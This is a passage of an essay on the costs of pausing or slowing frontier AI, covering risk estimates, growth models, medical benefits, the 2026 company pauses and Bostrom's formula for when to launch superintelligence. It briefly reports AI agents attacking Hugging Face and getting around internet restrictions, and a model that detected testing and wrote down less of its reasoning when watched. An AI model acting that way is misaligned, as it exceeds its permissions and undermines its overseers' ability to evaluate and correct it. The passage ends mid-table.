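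Ord's updates barely affect the threshold. He thinks the danger from climate change has fallen because emissions are heading for the lower half of the range scientists once considered, and because extreme warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide now looks less likely. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* suggests that "mixed" would be a fairer summary, given the recent run of very hot years. Ord thinks nuclear war has become more likely because Russia invaded Ukraine and because the last big American–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in February 2026. But even if the risk of nuclear catastrophe had doubled, the threshold would rise by only 0.001 points.

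One argument implies that all these estimates are far too low. In 2014 Bostrom judged the danger of waiting to be small compared with the danger of launching. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, responds with evidence from astronomy. We can detect around ten billion trillion stars but have seen no sign of another civilization, so something must prevent almost all of them from producing one that spreads through space. It probably isn't rogue AI, since an AI that killed its makers and then spread would itself be visible. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is therefore probably some other danger. But the obstacle may lie behind us, because life may hardly ever begin, and an AI could also destroy its makers without spreading.

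### Getting through the dangerous period faster

Ord gives each danger a single probability for the whole century. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the yearly risk change as technology advances, and conclude that faster progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm.

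Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year before it reaches a safe one. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the risk is about 5%.

Stopping would be worse than either, because a civilization that stayed at the dangerous stage would have roughly even odds of lasting 700 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of progress, but faster progress can make it happen earlier, which matters to people alive now.

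Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the yearly risk to rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, because "safety is a luxury". Additional income matters less to richer people, so they give up more of it for safety. Pollution often follows the same pattern, which economists call a Kuznets curve.

In the model, humanity's long-run survival depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The parameter γ is the percentage by which that value falls when income rises by 1%. If γ is above 1, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, even a government that balances safety and income perfectly never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with the economic research they cite.

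In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65%. Suddenly gaining ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill would lower it by about 0.65 points, but a standstill that cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5% would gain far more than it lost.

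### When faster is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when all technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve at their own pace, which reduces the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. They also say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of viruses may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down research in general. A slowdown of frontier AI is similarly selective, since work on vaccines and virus detection could continue.

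The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, doubling the pace might quadruple the yearly risk, and the total would double. Stopping altogether would then be safest. Amodei raises a similar concern, that AI's self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control it.

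Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes speed more likely to help even here, partly because some safety work covers many experiments at once. For example, monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses protects people from viruses that escape from any of its laboratories. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be provided separately in each laboratory.

The largest doubt is whether governments will adopt good policy. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest by a rival, and will do so however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the world's most powerful countries when they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse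 their result.

*Summary*, a forum post on the philosopher David Thorstad's work, describes his different objection that the early draft assumed consumption creates the danger, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version avoids this problem because the danger in that version rises directly with technology unless governments act.

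Some supporters of fast AI have drawn stronger conclusions from the paper. James Pethokoukis wrote in *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concluded that risk "is outrun". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, and that it doesn't support Andreessen if he thinks society should never sacrifice much for safety. In their model, growth helps largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

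The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good reason not to freeze all technology, but a weaker reason not to slow frontier AI, because the rest of the economy would keep growing. The 2024 simulation assumes growth of only 2% a year, about what Americans have had without advanced AI.

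### Would AI shrink the other dangers?

Bostrom's claim concerns a superintelligence that does what people want. AI systems that arrive earlier can help attackers as well as defenders.

Medicine offers some of the best evidence of protection. Before 2020 the fastest vaccine had taken ten years to develop, Ord says, but several were ready for COVID-19 within a year. Frontier AI contributed little to that, but AI has since improved the tools. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the shapes of only about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of 200 million. Knowing the shape of a virus's proteins helps researchers design vaccines and drugs against it. Even so, China did not approve Mprosevir, its AI-assisted COVID-19 drug, until more than six years after the pandemic began.

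The same knowledge could help someone make a virus. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but Ord points out that the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will try. He thinks language models are giving more people that ability. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects estimates of such risks, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts thought AI could raise the chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. This is a forecast, and most epidemics come nowhere near ending civilization.

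AI's benefits and dangers are both clearer in computer security. In May 2026, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily, Google reported that a well-known criminal group had planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google linked the flaw's discovery to AI. It warned the maker and probably stopped the attack, but its chief threat analyst thought there were "probably many more" such flaws in criminal hands. A model that finds flaws can help a company repair its software or help a thief break in, so the advantage may go to whoever uses it first. AI can also carry out the attack itself, as OpenAI's own agents did that summer.

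AI could also make war more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rapid advances could upset the balance of power, and expect countries to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate AI. Better sensors might expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, making governments fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that very fast progress could bring bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has imagined before governments are ready for them.

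AI could do little to reduce the risk of human extinction from natural disasters, because that risk is already small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Even if AI removed all of this risk, a one-year delay would lead to at most about 9,000 deaths on average.

If AI increases the other dangers before it reduces them, how much risk a pause adds depends on when it happens. Suppose AI can help terrorists before it can protect people from them, and this makes engineered pandemics five times as likely as Ord estimated. The yearly risk from all the non-AI dangers would rise from 0.035% to about 0.17%. A ten-year pause before this stage would add 0.35 percentage points of risk, and the same pause during it would add about 1.7. The early pause would only delay the more dangerous stage, but it would leave time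 to prepare.

Ord describes two protections that don't require superintelligence. One is sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown virus in waste water before anyone had symptoms. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming people. Both would work against many different viruses without helping an attacker. A government that adopted them during a slowdown would reduce the risk of waiting.

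## What a slowdown would actually delay

Testing waste water for unknown viruses doesn't require a new frontier model, and neither do many medical uses of AI, so a year's slowdown would delay some benefits by a year and others hardly at all. The earlier estimate that a one-year delay would lead to about 9 million more cancer deaths used a pass-through of 0.9 because it assumed that every cure depends on powerful AI, which isn't true of many benefits.

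### Tools that need no new frontier model

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind announced in 2025, predicts how a change in someone's DNA affects the activity of genes. DeepMind says training one such model took four hours. A law that stopped only the largest training runs wouldn't affect either system.

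The best-known antibiotic discovered with AI was found by a small neural network. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained it on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on bacteria they had measured, then used it to search a library of existing compounds. It picked out halicin, which killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infected mice. Years later halicin was still not a medicine, partly because new antibiotics earn too little to pay for their trials, and a larger AI model wouldn't have changed that.

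Hospitals can install existing AI software for reading scans even if nobody trains a more powerful general model. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 authorised medical devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read scans. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do. It is unclear how many lives this saves, because some of the additional cancers might never have killed anyone.

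Exempting specialised models from a slowdown carries some risk. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his blog, points out that AI can already design viruses that don't exist in nature. The model behind the best-known example was trained on genomes and was far smaller than a frontier model. Its viruses infect only bacteria, but a rule based on size would miss a similarly small model that could design more dangerous ones.

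The effects also depend on what is slowed. In a column for Mint, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, favours slowing data centre construction, partly because scarcer computing would make AI more expensive to use and so discourage companies from replacing workers. Hospitals and laboratories would also pay more. A limit on training, by contrast, would at first make AI cheaper to use, because companies could use idle training chips to serve customers.

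### Users who haven't caught up

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, everyone could keep using today's, which "could still transform science, medicine, and the economy". The estimate that AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in 2025 also suggests that existing AI could be used more widely. Rajan complains that AI may have solved a variant of one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but his bank still can't build a chatbot that sorts out a funds transfer.

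Slow adoption doesn't by itself make a slowdown harmless, any more than slow drug trials do. The loss shrinks only if users can prepare without the new model. In that case:

**start of the benefit = the arrival of the model or the readiness of its users, whichever is later**

Suppose a group of hospitals needs six years to link its records, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and can do all this with existing software. A better model would arrive in year two, or in year three with a slowdown. Patients would start to benefit in year six either way, so the pass-through, the share of the model's delay that becomes a delay in benefits, is zero. For a laboratory that could use the model the day it came out, the pass-through is 1.

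Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of the economy resembles the hospitals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate inventing AI methods from building products and from the spread of those products, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from electricity for decades after the first power stations opened, until they redesigned their buildings around electric motors. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, expects a shorter lag for AI. He gives even odds that AI will be widely used within ten years of becoming capable, whereas the personal computer took about twenty.

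People who want a slowdown can cite Narayanan and Kapoor to show that it would delay AI's benefits only a little, but both oppose drastic limits on AI. If AI spreads slowly, many of its dangers spread slowly too, so there is less need to stop. Slow adoption favours a slowdown only if the worst danger doesn't depend on AI spreading widely, for instance because a superintelligence could escape from the company that built it before any hospital had bought it.

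Better models may also be easier to adopt. A chatbot that answers questions is of little use to a bank until someone rebuilds the bank's systems around it, but a capable enough agent might do the rebuilding itself. Rajan notes that Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside ordinary companies to speed up adoption. If future models do this work, slowing frontier development would also delay the adoption of other AI tools.

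### What better general models would add

AlphaFold can't identify which protein a drug should target. Choosing a good target means weighing thousands of papers, genetic studies and old trial results. A general model could do that work, run the specialised tools and plan the next experiment. If choosing targets is what holds medicine back, medical progress depends on frontier models.

The best evidence that general models can do original research comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Like success in coding, success in mathematics is weak evidence about medicine, because nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients to check a proof.

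The public got the results in the manuscripts even though OpenAI had not released the model that wrote them. A developer that delays a release could likewise use its model to research cancer or Alzheimer's disease and publish the findings. Outside researchers could not ask the model their own questions during the delay, but patients might lose much less than the length of the delay suggests.

Investment in frontier models also supports other uses of AI. Investors finance chips and data centres because they expect frontier models to earn money, and specialised laboratories rent the same chips and hire from the same pool of engineers. A slowdown that frightened investors could therefore delay tools it wasn't aimed at. But other uses of AI depend only partly on this investment. DeepMind built AlphaFold years before chatbots had any revenue, with backing from Google's parent company, which earned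 most of its money from advertising.

The overall pass-through is an average of these groups, weighted by how many lives each could save. Suppose preventing half of the cancer deaths that AI could prevent takes only specialised tools and better use of existing models, which a slowdown doesn't delay. If preventing the other half takes future frontier models, with a pass-through of 0.9, the overall pass-through is 0.45. A one-year slowdown then leads to about 4.5 million more cancer deaths instead of 9 million. The even split is a guess. The largest estimates of lives lost depend on a treatment for ageing, which probably needs future models more than a better mammogram does, so its pass-through would stay closer to 0.9.

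How fast AI would improve without limits also matters. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people who signed the AI employees' letter of July 2026 want better doctors, better science, and AI that advances at least as fast as their opponents would like. He says they want to avoid a sudden leap once AI automates its own development. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it.

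Forgoing automated AI research can delay benefits even if AI keeps advancing at today's pace. If AI that finds cures would take six years at today's pace but two with automated research, a rule that holds AI to today's pace delays the cures by four years. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, concede that slowing AI could delay new cures. They suggest that with the right preparation, governments could manage the risks of automated research while AI's capabilities advanced faster, and spread more widely, than they do now. Little would be lost if that is possible and most of the benefits don't require the leap in capabilities that automated research might bring.

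### The pauses of 2026

AI companies tried several slowdowns in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, says OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

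OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, the capability that had alarmed OpenAI. Customers lost little, since a biologist, for example, could still use the model's other capabilities.

The pause also ended before anyone had settled the question behind it. According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The outside testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since rivals can win over a company's customers, investors and researchers every week it holds back.

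OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September the company said it would stop most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. This time users lost an improved model, although the one they had was only weeks old. Anthropic's pauses, the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run, affected future models, so existing customers lost nothing.

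If the whole industry had fallen three weeks behind in building the AI that Amodei describes, the earlier estimate would imply about half a million additional cancer deaths. But the date of a cure depends on when the first company builds that AI. If the leading firms are only a few months apart, a three-week pause at one of them may not change that date at all. Pauses by single companies therefore cause few additional deaths, and for the same reason they do little to make the world safer.

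Governments can also withhold a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the YouTube host Liron Shapira called the decision "boneheaded" but welcomed the proof that a government could act. Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the product was set back only briefly.

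Withholding a model delays some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that withholds an AI system useful for both attacking and defending computers. People without access try to steal the model, copy its behaviour or find a foreign equivalent. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. If the developer releases the system after a year, these rates imply an average delay of nearly eight months for the attackers and nearly nine for the defenders.

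Commey assumed the rates, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. Still, the reasoning also applies to medicine. A rich drug company can probably find a substitute for a withheld model, while a small university laboratory may have to wait the whole year. If a slowdown covered every developer in the world, nobody would have a substitute.

### Catching up with chips and methods

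Developers keep improving their methods during a pause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The plausible range is five to fourteen months.

Suppose companies would otherwise quadruple the computing power they use for training each year. In a normal year they gain two doublings from computing and one and a half from better methods, or three and a half in all. If a law froze the size of training runs for a year but did not restrict research, they would still gain the one and a half doublings from better methods. They would end the year about seven months behind schedule instead of twelve.

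After a pause required by law, AI developers could make up much of the lost time. If chip factories kept working during a one-year pause, developers would have an additional year's worth of chips when it ended, and their next training run could be as large as the one the law had prevented. The lasting delay might be only the few months it takes to train and test the model. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause if researchers have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that does research could have the opposite effect.

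Catching up would also bring back much of the danger. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" once companies could use their accumulated chips. Safety researchers would have had an extra year to study the old models, but less time than usual to study each new one. To keep the safety benefit, a government would have to limit how quickly companies sped up after the pause, which would also delay AI's benefits.

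Improving methods also limit how long a pause can last. If they halve the computing power needed every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match a leader that has stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for a few years by controlling chips, but he seriously doubts it could do so for decades.

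### Would a pause end?

A brief moratorium could turn into the permanent ban that Bostrom fears without any government deciding on one, because officials could simply keep extending it. The case for another year may look as good next year as it does now. If officials extend a one-year pause each year with probability *r*, it lasts on average

**1 ÷ (1 − *r*) years**

At *r* = 0.5 that is two years, and at *r* = 0.9 it is ten.

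*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a reason to expect a high *r*. If companies must prove that a new system is safe, they may never succeed, because the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions from the people testing it. According to the post, it is doubtful that anyone could meet this standard in decades, let alone six months.

An investment collapse could have a similar effect even if the pause were not extended. AI companies have committed huge sums to chips because they expect revenue to grow rapidly. If a pause undermined that expectation, lenders might withdraw and chip makers might cancel factories, and the industry would have to rebuild before it could advance again.

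The main reply is that the technology is too valuable to leave alone. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a post that favors pausing soon, warns that human-level AI would earn so much money that companies would be greatly tempted to keep going. The same temptation would work against a pause that had already started. Investors could also return, since an industry that collapses because of a ban still has customers who want its product. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that society has changed its mind about many things in the last century, so it is unlikely to go without AGI forever.

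Secret projects or rival countries could also cut a pause short. If one of them broke any pause within five years, a pause that officials extended 90% of the time would last about four years on average instead of ten. This is the most dangerous way for a pause to end, because the developer who breaks it is unlikely to be the most careful one.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, she expects that one successful pause would make the next much more likely, rather than use up the chance of a later one. That would be good for safety, because governments can't stop a whole industry the moment they notice danger, and practice would help them. But if she is right, an estimate of the lives lost because of a first pause should include some of those lost because of later ones.

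Past moratoria suggest that the rules for restarting matter a great deal. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombined DNA until they understood the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, drew up safety levels for different experiments and went back to work. Within eight years American patients could buy genetically engineered insulin. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, without setting conditions for restarting its reactors. It closed the last of them in 1990 and has not run one since.

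### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Italy lacked what Carlsmith calls "green-lighting," a procedure for approving further development once it is safe enough. He prefers standards that apply at every new level of AI capability to a single pause that everyone expects to solve the problem. Such standards reduce the risk of an accidental ban, and they lead to fewer deaths from delay if the safety work turns out to be easy.

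He thinks such a system is feasible within one country. A company would submit its evidence to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets. It is much harder between rival countries, because an American company seeking approval from an international body would have to explain its methods to inspectors, some of whom might work for China. The United States and China might therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on when to restart, in which case a pause would drag on.

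Carlsmith disputes the common view that each country would break an agreement to slow down whatever the other did. He argues that a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In his illustration, extinction is 50% likely if a country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if neither does. The country would rush if it expected its rival to rush. But if it expected its rival to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which a better position in the surviving world might not justify. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush in any case.

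He says that if someone admits humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet refuses to consider it, then for those cases "our plan is to die". But he also lists drawbacks that supporters of a slowdown tend to play down. A slowdown delays whatever only the restricted AI could provide, and leaves people exposed to pandemics and war for longer. It could let authoritarian countries catch up. Worst of all, in his view, enforcing it worldwide might concentrate dangerous power in one government or a single international project.

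These last two costs differ from the others because they don't involve later cures. An authoritarian government that took the lead in AI might develop the same cancer drugs on the same date but have far more power over who received them. Calculations of lives lost to delay include neither this danger nor the similar danger of one company winning a race run at full speed.

Carlsmith still favours delay. He thinks that with ideal coordination a few years of restraint would be worthwhile, and that governments should prepare the means to slow down even if they never use them. He criticises campaigners who would pause AI over a risk of 1% or less, or would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety. These standards leave out the people who die during the wait.

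### When an accident causes the delay

Caution might even bring the benefits sooner. If a frontier model caused a disaster, the public reaction could delay AI much longer than a planned slowdown would. Cruise, for example, had to suspend its driverless service after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

Nuclear power is the obvious comparison. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its reactors within months and planned to close the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) estimates that the phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the lost electricity and polluted the air. By comparison, Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

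Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who advise the American government on AI security, expect something similar. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they describe an AI incident in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Donald Trump would then ask Xi Jinping to stop Chinese development as well. They don't think either country could yet check that the other had complied.

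A planned slowdown makes the benefits arrive earlier on average if

**fall in the chance of an accident × years of delay the accident would cause > years of planned slowdown**

Suppose a one-year slowdown cut the chance of a disaster from 15% to 5%, and a disaster would lead to a twenty-year ban. The slowdown would cause one year of delay but avoid two years of expected delay, and it would also reduce the expected deaths from the disaster itself. If the ban lasted only five years, the slowdown would avoid only half a year of expected delay.

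The reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody, hints at the effect of smaller accidents. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists it among the events that brought fear of AI into ordinary politics, and reports that Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, then still a draft, included twenty-year prison sentences. Yet the companies soon resumed much of their work, and Trump resisted new limits. An accident without victims seems to delay development by weeks, while the Harrises' accident could delay it by years. There is very little evidence about cases in between.

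Grace's post describes the opposite fear, that if governments pause AI and no danger appears, an angry public will make later safety rules harder to pass. That backlash would be weaker if the pause were short and few people noticed the loss. A slowdown of frontier training also can't prevent an accident with models already in use. Some of those are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no government can recall.

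## Calculations of the best time to launch

Waiting a year to launch superintelligence could save lives if the launch became safer in the meantime, even if the wait postponed the whole benefit by a year. The best length of wait depends on how fast people die during it and how fast the danger of launching falls. Several researchers have built models that weigh these two rates against each other.

### Binder's rule

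The simplest is the 2021 model behind Damon Binder's rule, which weighs the danger of launching against the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else ends civilization. The chance that humanity comes through is

**chance of lasting until the launch × chance that the launch succeeds**

Waiting lowers the risk that the launch fails but raises the risk that a background hazard strikes first. Binder's rule is to launch when the yearly proportional growth in the chance of success equals the yearly background hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% and a launch today has a 95% chance of success, waiting another year makes sense only if it raises that chance by at least 0.095 percentage points.

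If safety work cuts the risk of launching by the same proportion every year, the rule becomes a threshold. Humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to

**δ ÷ (δ + r)**

where *δ* is the background hazard and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the threshold is about 1%. With the 0.035% a year implied by Toby Ord's estimates of the non-AI dangers, it is 0.33%, and a launch that carries a 10% risk today should wait about 32 years.

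Binder also showed that as long as the background hazard never falls to zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because it would otherwise certainly perish at some point. He worried that those who face more danger than humanity as a whole would launch too early. A government that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would accept a launch risk of about 9%. If someone then published a safety method that cut the risk from 12% to 7%, that government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Sharing safety research could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

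### How long to run a dangerous machine

In 2024 Charles Jones asked how long to keep using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual chance of extinction. Safety doesn't improve in his model, so the only decision is when to stop. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the answer depends heavily on how fast additional consumption loses value as people get richer, and people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

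A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the value of consumption matters so much. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 8% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and both the growth and the danger end when people switch it off. Suppose also that people today value a year of life at five times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 8% more consumption is worth more than avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything, which holds until people value a year of life at eight times their annual consumption.

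How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly the value of another dollar falls as they get richer. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, people should stop after about 37 years, when they are 20 times as rich and have run a 31% risk of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, they should stop after five years, when they are 50% richer and have run a 5% risk. Both assumptions are common in economics.

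Longer lives don't lose value in this way, because extinction takes away life, which is also what medicine provides. In a population of 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average. If a year of running the AI produced treatments that permanently lowered the death rate by a quarter of a percentage point, they would save 20 million lives a year and make up for the risk in four years. The argument for accepting danger from AI is therefore much stronger when it relies on cures than on income.

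### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on ordinary deaths. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he objects that someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway. He therefore prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease, who might live for several more months without a bypass but has a small and growing risk of dying each day.

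The first calculation compares launching now with never launching. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person roughly 40 more years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would have 1,400 more on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

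**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on how much longer and better people would live with superintelligence. If it cured many diseases but not ageing, and raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67%. Bostrom allows for this by weighting each year by its quality, as health economists do with quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

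An average also doesn't show how the years are divided among people. Bostrom notes that the risk could instead stand for the share of people whom a launch would kill. By the same arithmetic, a launch that killed 96 of every 100 people and gave the other four 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because the average would be 56 years per person, but hardly anyone would agree to it. The calculation also counts only people who are already alive, an approach many ethicists reject.

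Even if its assumptions are accepted, the 97% figure is little help in deciding when to launch, because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching, which is the worst alternative. A patient who would accept a 90% risk of dying in surgery rather than die untreated should still wait a month if a better surgeon will arrive by then.

### The formula for waiting

To find the best date, Bostrom adds up the years that people alive today can expect if the launch comes after *t* years. They live some years while they wait. Those who survive both the wait and the launch then get 1,400 more on average. The total is largest when the wait is

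**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

- *t\** is the best wait, in years.
- *p₀* is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If it falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a yearly fall of 10% gives *r* = 0.105.
- *m₀* is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
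- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the expression is 1.07 and the wait is about eight months. At 5% it is 0.27, so there is no reason to wait.

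As in Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe falls to a threshold. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the threshold is 18.6%, whatever the initial risk. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived the launch, so the delay would lose about as many lives as it saved.

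Binder's threshold is so much lower because he counts only dangers that could end civilization, a hazard of perhaps 0.035% a year, while Bostrom counts every death, at 2.5% a year. A launch with a 10% risk should wait 32 years at Binder's rate but should not wait at Bostrom's.

The table applies the formula to other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
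|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety improves at a middling pace. If safety improves very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it improves very slowly, a long wait is useless unless the risk is extreme. For example, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately, because waiting a year would remove only half a percentage point of risk.

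The 1,400-year figure has little effect on the best time to launch, though it looks arbitrary and online commenters on the paper said so. Even if people never died after a successful launch (*m₁* = 0), the wait in the 50% case would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the gain is large enough, the timing depends mainly on people's chance of living to receive it.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

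People often care less about benefits in the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom's middle value is 3% a year. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries after a successful launch much more than the value of the next few decades, so people have less reason to risk those decades and should wait longer to launch.

Life after the launch might also be better than life now, which is a reason to hurry. When the difference is big enough, discounting shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the good years. Suppose life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should still wait about three and a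 half years in this case, since dying at the launch would mean missing it.

Finally, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom models this risk aversion with a utility function in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical result from studies of how people trade length of life against risk. Under this function, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the break-even risk in a choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 93%.

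The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, with progress of 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
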